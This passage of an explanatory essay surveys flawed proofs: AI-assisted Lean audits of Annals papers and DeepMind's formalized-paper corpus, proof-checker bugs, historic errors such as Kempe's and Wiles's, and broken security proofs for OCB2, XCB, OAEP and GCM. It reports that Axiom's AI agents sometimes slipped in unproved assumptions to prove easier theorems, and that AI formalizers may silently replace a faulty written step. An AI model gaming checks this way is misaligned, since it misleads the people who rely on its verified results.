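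- A theorem about random structures bounds a positive quantity by a multiple of log ℓ. When ℓ = 1, the logarithm is 0 and the bound is impossible.

Human reviewers had already caught slips in two other papers. One had "least" instead of "greatest", and the other left out the requirement that its sets be measurable, meaning that they can be assigned a size. In total, nine of the 50 papers had a slip in a main theorem or a definition it uses.

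Strictly speaking, the seven omissions were fatal to the results as printed. By Lamport's more forgiving standard, the share of false results in this sample would be close to zero, compared with 13% of the papers Bergman reviewed. The *Annals* may publish more reliable papers, but the two samples differ in too many ways to be sure.

There is better evidence that the corrected theorems are true. By 2 October 2026, outside teams had submitted Lean proofs for 40 of the 50 statements, and the benchmark's checker had accepted them. Any remaining false theorem must therefore be among the other ten. Browning and colleagues report no refutations of those ten.

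The 40 proofs are weaker evidence about the arguments that the journal printed. A team could submit any proof of the statement, whether or not it used the author's method, so a printed proof might still contain a fatal gap. The sample also favors theorems that are easy to state in Lean. The team had sorted 207 papers into five levels of difficulty, and it formalized 36 of the 40 papers at the easiest level but none of the 74 at the two hardest. Long, technical statements are more likely to be missing a condition, so the true rate for the journal could be higher than 14%.

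### Google DeepMind's Formal Papers

Google DeepMind's collection of papers formalized by AI systems, including Gemini 4, is far larger. On the project's website, *Formal Papers*, the company describes it as an "Experimental AI-Formalized Mathematics Corpus" and shows the original statements beside the formal ones.

Root.cz's *Google DeepMind obrací role a nechává AI prověřovat lidskou matematiku* gives the number of papers as 25,031, while Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind formalizes thousands of scientific papers with AI* (2026) cites an outside survey that found 27,939 on 5 December. About 90% of the papers date from 2021 to 2026, and some are preprints that no journal has refereed.

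The 1,109 papers with a "refuted key result" make up about 4% of the collection. For each, the AI translated a claim into Lean and produced a counterexample that Lean accepted. 新智元 compares an AI that mistranslates a claim to a pupil who copies a problem down wrongly and then solves the wrong problem perfectly.

Google DeepMind warns that humans still need to check that the formal statements match the original ones. A mismatch may come from an assumption that the author left implicit, a convention of the field or a mistranslation. The AI may also have worked from an outdated version of the paper. The records that 新智元 describes are labelled to show that AI agents have reviewed them and that nobody has contacted the authors.

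A few of the records show how much the objections differ in weight:

- *A missing condition.* A paper on Bayesian learning assumed that a loss function, which measures how badly a model fits, reaches its minimum. The AI gave a curve that falls towards 0 forever without reaching it. Several theorems depended on the assumption, and the AI added the missing condition and proved corrected versions.
- *A partial repair.* A 2025 paper in the *Journal of Modern Dynamics* claims that certain averages approach 1. According to the AI's report, their real part stays at one half. The AI repaired this step with a different approximation, but raised further objections to the paper that it could not resolve.
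- *No repair.* A paper at ICALP 2026, a refereed computer science conference, adds a rule to a proof system to make it more powerful. The AI objects that the rule already follows from the old ones, so the system gains nothing. The objection affects three claims, and the AI offers no way to save them.

Root.cz also reports that about 75% of the papers have remarks on smaller discrepancies. As in MathArena's search for counterexamples, slight defects far outnumber serious ones. The true error rate could be above or below 4%, because mistranslations push that figure up and false claims that the AI failed to refute push it down. The *Annals* team made mistakes in 11 statements and the papers in 7, though the team were careful specialists who spent ten months on 50 theorems. It would be surprising if a system that translated tens of thousands of papers did much better.

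The collection has another weakness, which it shares with ordinary papers. When a paper relies on a known theorem that nobody has yet formalized, the system adds that theorem as an extra axiom, which DeepMind calls a *megatheorem*. Lean then checks the paper's own steps but assumes the cited result. If the AI misstated a megatheorem so that it was false, Lean could derive almost anything from it, including a refutation of a correct claim. Radar Digital notes that each paper's record lists these dependencies, so readers can at least find them. Axiom's proof of the classification has no such extra axioms.

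### A false lemma and a false theorem

Cases with fewer papers can be easier to interpret, because people have followed them up. In 2024, mathematicians working towards Kevin Buzzard's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem needed the theory of divided powers, which provides a substitute for xⁿ/n! in number systems where one cannot divide by n!. They were following a 1960s paper by Norbert Roby, and one of its lemmas turned out to be false. Number theorists had built on Roby's theory for decades. Specialists soon found a way to do without the lemma, so the theory still held.

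A 2006 physics paper by Maniatis, von Manteuffel, Nachtmann and Nagel on the two Higgs doublet model fared worse when checked. The model adds a second set of Higgs fields to the standard theory of particles. It makes physical sense only if its potential energy is stable, meaning that the energy cannot fall without limit. The paper stated a condition and claimed that it was necessary and sufficient for stability.

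Joseph Tooby-Smith of the University of Bath tried to add this theorem to a Lean library of physics. Machine Herald's *Lean Theorem Prover Catches First Non-Trivial Error in a Physics Paper* reports that he expected a routine job but found an unstable potential that satisfies the condition. The condition is therefore not sufficient for stability, and the gap was fatal to the result. The original authors acknowledged the error and said they would publish an erratum.

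The practical damage may be limited. Many physicists consider only potentials made up entirely of fourth-power terms, and the error may not affect their analyses. Nobody has systematically checked the other papers that cite the theorem.

Tooby-Smith had picked the paper because it was a standard reference, not because he suspected an error. That makes the case more worrying than a collection of known failures would be, but it is still one case, and it attracted attention because the theorem failed. Physicists also usually spell out fewer steps than mathematicians do, which makes their errors easier to miss.

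### What Lean does not check

In Lean, a fairly small program called the kernel does the final check of a proof. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, point out that the kernel certifies only that a given proof establishes a given formal statement. There can be errors in both the software and the statement.

Proof-checking software has had errors of its own. Before version 4.20.0 of Lean, a command called *apply?* could report success even though the kernel had never checked the theorem. At least three proofs claimed for the AI system DeepSeek-Prover-V2 depended on this bug. Another command, *native_decide*, relies on Lean's compiler as well as the kernel, and bugs there have let people prove contradictions.

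The kernel can fail too. In the summer of 2026, a bug in it let through a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, which says that if you start from any positive whole number and keep halving even numbers and replacing each odd n with 3n + 1, you will eventually reach 1. A false proof of a dull lemma that everyone believes would attract much less scrutiny than a disproof of such a famous conjecture. One precaution is to run important proofs through a second kernel written independently by other people, which is unlikely to have the same bug.

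Misformalization is far more common. The AI audits found mistakes in the team's own Lean statements for 11 of the 50 *Annals* papers (22%), after specialists had reviewed every file. The team corrected them before release, and nobody has found another since. By October 2026, FormalConjectures, a collection of mostly unsolved problems in Lean, had 3,604 statements, and its maintainers had accepted 511 fixes for misformalizations, about one for every seven statements. Some statements may have needed several fixes.

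Many of these mistakes come from details that a mathematician would not think about. In Lean, subtracting 3 from 2 gives 0 if the numbers are declared as natural numbers, and dividing 2 by 0 also gives 0. A formula can therefore look like the one in the paper but mean something else. Other mistakes make a theorem worthless instead of false. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found a problem whose assumptions contradicted each other, so any conclusion followed from them. In about 10,000 problems from five benchmarks and their variants, their programs found 398 defects that could be proved mechanically. The variants overlap, so these numbers do not give a defect rate.

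Axiom's agents caused a similar problem early in the work on the classification. When asked to prove a theorem, an agent would sometimes add an unproved assumption and then prove the easier version. Lean accepted these proofs, and the team had to delete tens of thousands of lines that depended on such assumptions. The project labels the released version as reviewed only by the team, so outside mathematicians still need to compare the final definitions with the usual ones.

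A correct Lean proof of a faithfully translated theorem does not show that the *written* proof is sound. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, distinguish two tasks. In the easier one, someone has already translated the theorem's statement correctly, and an AI must find any Lean proof of it, using the written proof as a guide. In the harder one, the AI must translate the written argument step by step without changing its meaning. Success at the easier task does not establish whether the written steps are valid, because the AI may have replaced a bad one without saying so.

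They argue that this happened with OpenAI's result on the equations of fluid flow, where the Lean proof does not match the written one. Other researchers found similar mismatches among the more than 700 AI-generated manuscripts that OpenAI has released, according to 新智元. A group at ETH Zurich has since built HumanLean, a system that helps people find such mismatches.

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose. By their measure, the problem is harder than deciding whether an arbitrary computer program will ever stop. This result concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show how often translations of ordinary papers go wrong. The 11 faulty files out of 50 are a better guide to that, at least for human translators working on statements alone.

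## Why did some small gaps destroy a theorem while others were filled?

The classification of finite simple groups held up despite false lemmas in its proof, partly because group theorists knew more than one way to reach the same conclusions. It is easier to see why a gap could or couldn't be filled in older cases, because mathematicians have had decades to attempt repairs. In three famous ones, we can identify the exact step that failed.

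### Kempe's colour swaps

In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a wrong proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that regions sharing a border have different colours. Brent (2021) notes in *Some instructive mathematical errors* that the proof stood for 11 years, as did another wrong proof that Peter Tait published in 1880.

Kempe took out one region, coloured the rest, and put the region back. He chose a region with at most five neighbours, which every map has because, by Euler's formula, the average number of neighbours is below six. If the neighbours use only three colours, the fourth is free for the missing region, but the case where they use all four is harder.

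The proof is correct when the missing region has four neighbours, coloured red, blue, green and yellow in order around it. The red neighbour and all the regions we can reach from it by passing only through red and green regions form what is now called a Kempe chain. Swapping red and green throughout the chain never puts the same colour on both sides of a border. If the chain doesn't reach the green neighbour, the swap turns the red neighbour green and frees red for the missing region. If it does, the chain and the missing region form a ring, with the blue and yellow neighbours on opposite sides. A blue-yellow chain can't cross this ring, so we can free blue instead by swapping blue and yellow in the chain that starts at the blue neighbour.

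With five neighbours, one colour appears twice. Say the colours are blue, red, blue, green and yellow in order, and call the two blue regions B₁ and B₂. If a red-green or red-yellow swap starting at the red neighbour frees red, we are done. Otherwise there are two rings:

- A red-green ring separates B₂ from the yellow neighbour. We can therefore swap blue and yellow in the chain from B₂, which turns B₂ yellow.
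- A red-yellow ring separates B₁ from the green neighbour. We can therefore swap blue and green in the chain from B₁, which turns B₁ green.

Kempe made both swaps, which leaves no neighbour blue. Each swap is legal on its own, but he had not shown that they are legal together. Both rings contain red regions, so they can cross. A yellow region in the chain from B₂ may then border a green region in the chain from B₁, and the two swaps turn both of them blue. Making the swaps one after the other doesn't help, because the first can break the ring that made the second safe.

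In 1890 Percy Heawood published a map of 25 regions on which this happens. Four colours are enough for Heawood's map, so it refutes Kempe's method but not his theorem. Heawood also saw that the method proves the weaker theorem that five colours are always enough. The only hard case is then a region whose five neighbours all have different colours, and a single swap frees a colour for it.

The gap was fatal to Kempe's proof, and the four-colour theorem went unproved for another 86 years. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used some of Kempe's ideas when they proved it in 1976, but they needed a computer to check 1,834 configurations. Brent says readers later found fairly minor errors in that proof too, which Appel and Haken corrected in a 1989 book.

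### Grunwald's theorem and the number 16

A whole number a is an nth power *modulo* a prime p if some whole number x makes xⁿ − a divisible by p. Wilhelm Grunwald's theorem of 1933 is about more general number systems, but for whole numbers it implies that if a is an nth power modulo all but finitely many primes, then a is an nth power. George Whaples later published a second proof. Both proofs were wrong, and in 1948 Shianghao Wang found a counterexample, which anyone can check by factoring:

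x⁸ − 16 = (x⁴ − 4)(x⁴ + 4) = (x² − 2)(x² + 2)(x² − 2x + 2)(x² + 2x + 2).

The last two factors are (x − 1)² + 1 and (x + 1)² + 1. So p divides x⁸ − 16 for some x whenever 2, −2 or −1 is a square modulo p. At least one always is. Modulo an odd prime, the product of two non-squares is a square, so if neither −1 nor 2 is a square, their product −2 is.

So 16 is an eighth power modulo every odd prime. For example, 3⁸ − 16 = 6,545 = 5 × 7 × 11 × 17, so 3⁸ is congruent to 16 modulo 5, 7, 11 and 17. But 16 is not the eighth power of a rational number, because its only real eighth roots, √2 and −√2, are irrational.

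Wang published a corrected theorem in 1950. For whole numbers, Grunwald's statement is true whenever 8 does not divide n. If 8 does divide n, a can also be 2 to the power n/2 times an nth power. For n = 8, these exceptions are the products of 16 and an eighth power. In the more general number systems the condition is longer, but exceptions still occur only when 8 divides n.

Testing the original claim on every power from squares to seventh powers would have revealed nothing wrong. The claim first fails at eighth powers, because the 8th roots of 1 have a different symmetry structure. For a power of an odd prime, repeating one symmetry of the corresponding roots of 1 produces all the others. No single symmetry does this for 8, and an argument that treats 2 like any other prime misses the difference. The gap was fatal to the result as stated, although the corrected version excludes only a narrow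 family of cases.

### The missing bound in Wiles's proof

Andrew Wiles announced his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in June 1993. Ken Ribet had shown that a solution to Fermat's equation would produce an elliptic curve that is not *modular*. An elliptic curve is given by an equation such as y² = x³ + Ax + B, and it is modular if the numbers of solutions of that equation modulo different primes match the coefficients of a modular form, a highly symmetric function. Wiles therefore set out to prove that every elliptic curve in a large class is modular.

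1. Record how the symmetries of the algebraic numbers permute a few special points on the curve. In the main case, mathematicians already knew that this crude record comes from a modular form.
2. Consider all the finer records, called lifts, that agree with the crude one and meet certain conditions. The curve supplies one of them. A ring R describes all these lifts, and a ring T describes those that come from modular forms.
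3. Prove that R and T are the same. Every lift, including the curve's own, then comes from a modular form.

Wiles reduced the third step to comparing two finite numbers. The first is the size of a *Selmer group*, which measures how much R allows a known modular lift to vary. The second measures how closely different modular forms agree. The first number is always at least as large as the second, and R equals T if they are equal. So Wiles needed an upper bound on the size of the Selmer group.

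In his 1993 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, Andrew Wiles needed an upper bound on the size of a Selmer group. He tried to get it by extending a method of Victor Kolyvagin and Matthias Flach, which limits the size of such a group by constructing a family of related elements called an Euler system. The family he constructed lacked some of the properties that the bound required.

According to Nautilus' *How Math's Most Famous Proof Nearly Broke* (2015), the journal divided Wiles's manuscript among six reviewers. Nick Katz spent two months checking his part with Luc Illusie, and emailed Wiles whenever they could not follow a step. Wiles kept supplying fixes until late August, when one of his explanations didn't satisfy them. Brent compares this with Henri Poincaré's prize essay on the motion of three bodies. The editor Edvard Phragmén asked about passages he found hard to understand, and Poincaré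 eventually admitted that his proof of the solar system's stability was invalid. His corrected essay was about twice as long and contained the discovery of chaos.

Wiles and his former student Richard Taylor first tried small corrections to the Euler system, but these failed. In September 1994, while trying to understand exactly why, Wiles realized that what he had learned from the failed method could rescue an approach he had abandoned three years earlier.

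The new argument bounds the Selmer group indirectly. As mathematicians now usually present it, it first relaxes the conditions on the lifts at r extra primes, each of which leaves remainder 1 when divided by a high power of 3. This enlarges both rings. Taylor and Wiles could choose the primes so that the larger R still needs only r generators, while the larger T has, in the limit of ever higher powers of 3, at least r independent directions. R maps onto T, and a ring with r generators can have at most r independent directions, so in the limit the two rings coincide. Removing the extra primes gives R = T in the simplest case, which gives the missing bound. Wiles already had an argument for extending the result to the other cases.

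As far as anyone knows, the gap was fatal to the 1993 proof of the bound, but the proof as a whole could be repaired because the reduction to the bound still held. The repair took two leading number theorists about a year, and Nautilus reports that they were close to giving up. Few published theorems would attract that much work, so a gap in an obscure paper may look fatal only because nobody has tried hard to close it.

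### Four gaps with other endings

Dehn's lemma says that if a disc in a three-dimensional space crosses itself, but not near its edge, then the same edge also bounds a disc with no crossings. Max Dehn tried to prove this in 1910 by cutting and regluing the disc to remove the crossings, but Hellmuth Kneser found in 1929 that the procedure doesn't always work. Christos Papakyriakopoulos published a proof by a different method in 1957.

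In 1961 Jan-Erik Roos published a theorem giving conditions under which a certain obstruction to taking inverse limits vanishes. An inverse limit assembles an object from an endless sequence of approximations. Mathematicians relied on the theorem for decades before Amnon Neeman constructed a counterexample in 2002. In 2006 Roos proved that the theorem holds if the category, meaning the collection of objects under study, has a set of generators from which the other objects can be built. Many categories that mathematicians use meet this condition, which helps explain why the theorem had caused so little trouble.

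I. N. Baker claimed in 1970 that a transcendental entire function, such as eᶻ + z, has at most one completely invariant domain, which is a region of the plane that contains exactly the points the function sends into it. Rempe-Gillen and Sixsmith (2018), in *On connected preimages of simply-connected domains under entire functions*, explain that Baker assumed there were two such regions and drew a four-sided figure with two opposite sides in these regions. He argued that the function would have to send this bounded figure to an unbounded one, which is impossible. Julien Duval noticed in 2016 that the image can be bounded if one of the regions loops around and crosses the figure's image again.

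Rempe-Gillen and Sixsmith then showed that no argument of this kind can work. Baker had used only the regions' shapes and the fact that the points landing in each region form a single connected piece. The function eᶻ + z has infinitely many separate regions with these properties. These regions are not completely invariant, so the counterexample rules out Baker's method but does not settle whether his theorem is true. *Sum of the exponential and a polynomial* (2024) still lists the theorem as a conjecture.

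One attempted repair also failed. *A complementary proof of Baker's theorem of completely invariant components* (Domínguez and Sienra, 2018) followed Baker's ideas and added arguments for the case he missed. But according to Rempe-Gillen and Sixsmith, the new proof makes no essential use of what happens when the function is applied repeatedly, so it would also rule out the eᶻ + z example.

Semyon Alesker's *Continuous rotation invariant valuations on convex sets*, published in the *Annals*, included a theorem about valuations, which are ways of measuring shapes that add up the way volume does. He withdrew the theorem in a two-page note, *Erratum to "Rotation invariant valuations on convex sets"*, and nobody seems to know whether it is true.

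### A tally of famous failures

Volunteers maintain an online list of incomplete and incorrect proofs. It has 69 entries, if we count each bullet point or named topic once. The entries fall into four groups according to what happened to the result.

| Outcome | Entries |
|---|---|
| The result is true, and somebody later proved it or completed the original proof | 25 |
| The result is false as stated | 29 |
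| The work proposed a system of axioms or rules that turned out to be inconsistent | 5 |
| The result is open, disputed or too vague to judge | 10 |

Some of these verdicts required judgment. The list still gives the telescope conjecture as open. Douglas Ravenel announced a refutation in 1992 and later withdrew his argument, but other mathematicians disproved the conjecture in 2023, so his conclusion was correct and the entry is among the 25. The Jacobian conjecture, which is among the 29, says that a polynomial map in n variables has a polynomial inverse if its Jacobian determinant, which measures how the map stretches volume, is a nonzero constant. Several mathematicians published incomplete proofs of it, including Beniamino Segre, who published three. In 2026 Levent Alpöge found counterexamples for every n above 2.

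By this count, 54% of the results now settled as true or false were false. That figure is a poor estimate of the share of false results among flawed proofs in general, because people chose the entries for being notable. Gaps that an author fills within a week don't get onto such a list, and neither do errors in papers that nobody reads, even fatal ones. Maurice Lecat's 1935 catalogue of mathematicians' errors fills more than a hundred pages, mostly with trivial mistakes, and a tally of that book would look very different.

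The entries also differ in kind. Leonhard Euler's claim about Graeco-Latin squares was only a conjecture, and George Miller miscounted the groups of order 64 as 294, when there are 267. At least seven of the 29 false results, including Grunwald's and Roos's, become true once somebody adds a condition or a missing object. Counting these seven as true would lower the false share to 41%.

### Four possible explanations

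Mathematicians had good reasons besides the flawed proof to believe some of these results. People had coloured many maps with four colours and never needed a fifth, and mathematicians had proved Fermat's Last Theorem for many exponents before Wiles began. Both theorems turned out to be true. Roos's theorem was much harder to test, because its counterexample needs a category that nobody would meet in ordinary work.

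This explanation covers only the result, not the proof. The maps that people had coloured were evidence that four colours are enough, but they gave no support to Kempe's double swap. The evidence can also mislead. In 1897 Franz Mertens conjectured, from numerical evidence, that a certain running total never exceeds √x in size. The total adds 1 for each whole number up to x that is a product of an even number of different primes, subtracts 1 for each product of an odd number, and ignores the rest. Brent recounts that Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele disproved the conjecture in 1985. Examples are useful evidence only if they include the kind of case where the claim would fail, and Grunwald's theorem does not fail for cubes, however many are tested.

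**An exceptional small case.** Small exceptional cases are a good place to look for errors, but we can't judge how serious an error is from the fact that it occurs in one. Grunwald's theorem fails because of the prime 2. Igor Shafarevich's 1954 proof that every finite solvable group is the symmetry group of some extension of the rational numbers also had a gap at the prime 2, but he filled it in 1989 and his theorem stands. When such a case does refute a theorem, the correction is often short, such as adding the missing condition n ≥ 3 in one of the *Annals* papers.

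Many of these mathematicians assumed, without saying so, that what works in one case, or one step at a time, works in all cases or all at once. Kempe made two swaps that were only safe separately. Lamé assumed unique factorization in number systems where it fails. Baker's figure is correct for regions that don't loop back, but he treated all regions as if they didn't. In his 282-page attempt at Burnside's problem, from 1973, John Britton assumed that some set of parameters satisfies a series of inequalities, but Sergei Adian pointed out that the inequalities contradict each other.

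This explains the fatal gaps in proofs better than the other three do. If an argument needs its steps to work together and they don't, checking each step again won't repair it. The author has to find a new way to make them work together, as Appel and Haken did, or settle for a weaker theorem. But this kind of failure doesn't settle whether the result is true. Kempe's theorem is true, Baker's is undecided, and Adian and Pyotr Novikov had already solved Burnside's problem correctly when Britton published his solution.

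This explanation could be a product of hindsight. Almost any mistaken generalization can be described as an assumption of uniformity, and many successful proofs contain the phrase "the other cases are similar". To test the explanation, someone would have to mark such steps in a random sample of proofs before knowing which ones fail.

**A borrowed lemma.** An author who cites a false result can make no mistake of their own and still end up with a broken proof. In 2021 Léo Agélas sent Brent a claimed proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis. At its heart was an argument from a refereed 2016 paper by Vassilev-Missana, who had stated an identity equivalent to

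2/ζ(s) = 2 − 2P(s) + P(s)² − P(2s).

Here ζ(s) is the sum of 1/nˢ over all positive whole numbers n, and P(s) is the sum of 1/pˢ over the primes. If we expand both sides, the left contains the term −2/30ˢ. The right has no such term, because it multiplies primes only two at a time and 30 has three prime factors. The error also shows up on a calculator, since at s = 2 the left side is about 1.2159 and the right side about 1.2230. Because the identity is false, the main step of Agélas's proof has no support.

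Borrowing does not always have this effect. Rempe-Gillen and Sixsmith traced the work built on Baker's argument and found the same flaw in six papers, including Baker's own. In five of the papers that used the doubtful theorems, they could save either the affected results or the main theorem that depended on them. Results in four papers had to count as open, and one published theorem was false, though no other paper had used it. They warned that the list might be incomplete.

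Three of the five rescued papers needed Baker's conclusion only for a restricted class of functions, for which Rempe-Gillen and Sixsmith could prove a substitute. The danger of a borrowed lemma therefore depends on how much of it the new proof uses. A proof that needs only the ordinary cases, rather than those at the edge of the lemma's range, may be safe even if the general statement is false.

### Do most flawed proofs have true conclusions?

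The essayist Gwern Branwen, in *The Existential Risk of Math Errors*, argues that flawed proofs of true results far outnumber proofs of false ones. The best-known cases fit this view, since Kempe, Dehn and Wiles were all right about their theorems. Mathematicians are probably better at judging which statements are true than at writing out every step. Most of the theorems in the *Annals* sample, once corrected, now have Lean proofs, which also supports Gwern's view.

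Lamport's count is the clearest evidence against the claim that flawed proofs of true results far outnumber false results. Of the 28 papers with serious errors that he found in Bergman's reviews, 11 contained a false result. Even if every result in the other 17 is true, the ratio is only about three to two. The sample is small, but Bergman reviewed ordinary papers, whereas historians remember famous ones. A famous theorem usually has independent evidence behind it and many people willing to repair its proof, both of which a minor lemma often lacks.

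The comparison also depends on when we make it. Before 2026, someone sorting the flawed proofs of the Jacobian conjecture would have had to call the result unknown, and might well have guessed that it was true. A statement can stay unresolved for decades because mathematicians who believe it look for a better proof and may never search seriously for a counterexample.

AI has made such searches much easier. The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs* reports on an essay by Timothy Gowers about ten problems that OpenAI solved. Gowers was very impressed, but noted that the famous results were counterexamples rather than theorems, and disputed whether one of them was a counterexample at all. If specialists had expected many of the refuted statements to be true, their confidence in other unproved statements deserves less weight. This is only indirect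 evidence against Gwern, because open conjectures haven't been checked the way published theorems have, and counterexamples may be easier for AI to find than long proofs.

The answer also depends on how strictly we read a theorem's statement, as it did with the *Annals* theorems. If we count Grunwald's and Roos's theorems as true because they hold once a modest condition is added, Gwern's claim becomes much more plausible.

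## What happens when a flawed proof protects something people attack?

Mathematicians who build on a flawed proof are often lucky, because the theorem is true anyway or they need only its ordinary cases. Cryptographers can rely less on such luck, because an attacker who finds one exception can use it against the banks, browsers and disk drives that depend on their schemes. Anyone who argues that a system is safe against deliberate misuse has the same problem.

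A security proof shows that breaking a scheme would require solving a problem that experts believe is hard, such as factoring a very large number. Koblitz and Menezes (2019), in *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security*, list four things it needs:

1. A precise description of the scheme.
2. A definition of the attacker, including what counts as success. In a *chosen-ciphertext attack*, for example, the attacker can ask for the decryption of any message except the one they want to read.
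3. Assumptions, such as that factoring is hard.
4. A *reduction*, which is a procedure that would solve the hard problem by using any successful attacker as a subroutine.

If nobody can solve the hard problem, nobody can break the scheme. The theorem usually includes an upper bound on an attacker's chance of success after a given amount of data. The proof thus gives us a reason to trust a new scheme, based on a well-studied problem that is believed to be hard. A flaw in the reduction removes that reason, but the scheme may still be secure.

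### OCB2 and the forgotten rule

Three of the four schemes below use a block cipher, usually AES, which scrambles 16 bytes at a time under a secret key. Nobody knows a fast way to break AES. Phillip Rogaway's 2004 scheme OCB2 uses the cipher to encrypt a message and compute a short tag that lets the recipient detect tampering. It came with a security proof, and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) adopted it in 2009.

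OCB2 applies the cipher E to a block M in two ways. Both first combine M with a secret mask Δ by XOR (written ⊕), which compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. One outputs E(Δ ⊕ M), and the other applies the mask again and outputs Δ ⊕ E(Δ ⊕ M). Anyone who gets both outputs for the same M and Δ can XOR them to get the mask. Rogaway knew this, and his paper had a rule against using both ways on the same input.

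The faulty step was assuming that OCB2 always follows the rule. OCB2 uses the double mask to encrypt an ordinary block and the single mask to decrypt the last block of a message. An attacker can submit a fake message whose last block makes the recipient's software repeat an input from an earlier encryption.

*Cryptanalysis of OCB2* (Inoue and Minematsu, 2018) presented this attack 14 years after the proof. An attacker who saw the encryption of one message, and knew almost all of its content, could forge another that the recipient would accept. The attack did not reveal secret messages, but *Plaintext Recovery Attack of OCB2* (Iwata, 2018) soon presented one that did. *Cryptanalysis of OCB2* (Inoue, Iwata and colleagues, 2019) combined the results and called them devastating. None of the attacks required breaking AES or heavy computation.

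The gap was fatal to the result, and the ISO working group advised people to stop using OCB2. A provably secure repair needs only one more XOR per message, but it is incompatible with existing OCB2 software. Other cryptographers had studied the scheme closely before the gap was found. Two of them, Aoki and Yasuda, had derived its security from weaker assumptions about the cipher, and they later agreed that their argument needed to be re-examined.

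### XCB's three flawed proofs

XCB encrypts disk sectors without making them longer. David McGrew and Scott Fluhrer proposed it in 2004 and published a revised version with a proof in 2007. An IEEE working group, which grew to 30 members, included it in a standard. *Another Look at XCB* (Chakraborty, Hernandez-Jimenez and Sarkar, 2013) reports that 49 people took part in the ballot and that the standard was approved in September 2010.

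The same three researchers found that XCB was insecure for messages whose length is not a multiple of 16 bytes. They gave a new proof for the remaining lengths, which include ordinary disk sectors. That proof passed peer review too, but it contained the same mistake as the first.

XCB computes one hash from the plaintext and another from the ciphertext, both with the same secret key. Both proofs assumed that an attacker could not make the XOR of the two hashes repeat. Bhati, Verbauwhede and Andreeva pointed out in *Breaking, Repairing and Enhancing XCBv2 into the Tweakable Enciphering Mode GEM* that the hash h is linear, meaning h(X ⊕ S) = h(X) ⊕ h(S). If an attacker XORs the same pattern S into both inputs, the two copies of h(S) cancel and the XOR of the hashes stays the same.

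The attack takes two requests:

1. Flip a pattern of bits S in the target ciphertext, leaving its last 16 bytes alone, and ask for the decryption.
2. Flip the same pattern in the plaintext that comes back, and ask for the encryption.

XCB hides most of a sector by XORing it with a stream of random-looking bits. Because of the cancellation, the second request uses the same stream as the target sector. The attacker knows the plaintext and ciphertext of that request, so they can calculate the stream and remove it from the target. This reveals all but the last 16 bytes of a 4,096-byte sector.

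By then the first proof was 17 years old. The cryptographers who wrote the two proofs confirmed the attack. *Breaking the IEEE Encryption Standard XCB-AES in Two Queries* (Bhati and Andreeva, 2025), a refereed account of it, appeared at CRYPTO, a leading cryptography conference. Peng Wang and colleagues independently found attacks that recover the whole sector. Those attacks also exposed a flaw in the proof for XCBv3, a repair that Bhati and colleagues had proposed.

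The two-request attack needs a device that will encrypt and decrypt on demand, so a thief with a switched-off laptop can't use it. The gap was still fatal to the result, because the theorem promised protection against attackers who have that access.

### OAEP, secure for another reason

OAEP mixes a message with random data before encrypting it with RSA or another function that is easy to compute but hard to reverse without a secret. Mihir Bellare and Phillip Rogaway published it in 1994, and it became the industry standard for RSA encryption. They proved that OAEP is "plaintext aware", which means roughly that nobody can produce a valid ciphertext without knowing the message inside. They claimed, without proof, that plaintext awareness makes OAEP secure against chosen-ciphertext attacks.

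In *OAEP Reconsidered*, Shoup found that the claim holds only if the attacker loses access to decryption before seeing the target ciphertext. An attacker who has intercepted a message may well keep asking for decryptions. The original argument was that decryptions can't help the attacker, because a simulator without the secret key could answer the same requests by looking through the random values used so far.

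Some of those values belong to the target ciphertext, and the attacker doesn't know them. A simulator that is given them has more power than the attacker, so it proves nothing about what the attacker could do alone. Without them, the simulator may fail on a ciphertext that the attacker made by altering the target.

Shoup then showed that no proof of the standard kind, which treats the attacker and the encryption function as black boxes, can close the gap, so the gap was fatal to the proof. He circulated this result in 2000, six years after the original paper, and published it in 2001.

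RSA-OAEP turned out to be secure anyway, "essentially by accident, rather than by design", as Shoup put it. He used RSA's special algebra to sketch a security proof for one version of RSA. *RSA-OAEP is Secure under the RSA Assumption* (Fujisaki, Okamoto and colleagues, 2000) then covered all versions. Its theorem assumes that an attacker can't recover even part of the encryption function's input. This is stronger than the usual assumption in general, but equivalent to it for RSA.

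So RSA users kept their scheme, but the theorem no longer had a valid proof for other functions. Shoup considered the reduction in the new proof too inefficient to mean much at typical key sizes, and he suggested a modified scheme, OAEP+, with a more efficient reduction.

### GCM and its larger bound

GCM encrypts a series of counter values and XORs the results with the message. If two messages share a counter value, an eavesdropper can XOR the matching ciphertext blocks and learn how the plaintexts differ. The starting counter depends on a *nonce*, a number that the sender must never reuse. McGrew and John Viega's 2004 security proof uses a lemma that gives an upper bound on the probability of such a counter collision.

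Eight years later, *Breaking and Repairing GCM Security Proofs* (Iwata, Ohashi and Minematsu, 2012) showed that the lemma is false. The designers' proofs of both privacy and authenticity depended on it. The paper also proved new bounds, which allow the attacker a larger chance of success than the designers had claimed but still count as a proof of security. The new bounds are better for nonces of exactly 96 bits.

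The repaired bounds contained a constant of 2²² (about four million). In *GCM Security Bounds Reconsidered*, Niwa, Ohashi and colleagues (2015) found nonces that make a collision so likely that the same method of proof could never make the constant much smaller. A different method reduced it to 32. The gap was fatal, in the strict sense, to the proof of the original bound, but nobody had to replace GCM.

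### The wider list of flawed proofs

These four schemes show the range of outcomes, but not how often each occurs. They also aren't independent cases, because Rogaway co-designed OAEP and designed OCB2, and McGrew co-designed both XCB and GCM. But the errors came from experienced cryptographers.

Koblitz and Menezes list ten major security proofs that contained errors, including those for OAEP, XCB and GCM. Going by publication dates, the median time before an error was reported in print was between seven and eight years. They also list 35 other types of scheme with at least one proof found to be flawed. They blame conference deadlines, pressure to publish, and the habit of putting proofs in appendices that reviewers don't have to read. Bellare and Rogaway warned that many of the field's proofs had become "essentially unverifiable".

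The survey does not give outcomes for the whole list, but it does for ten errors found by Mridul Nandi and his co-authors.

| What happened to the claim | Schemes | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Someone fixed the proof or proved the same claim another way | EMAC, PMAC_TBC1k, one signcryption scheme, one hash-function result | 4 |
| The repaired proof gives a looser bound | CBC-MAC | 1 |
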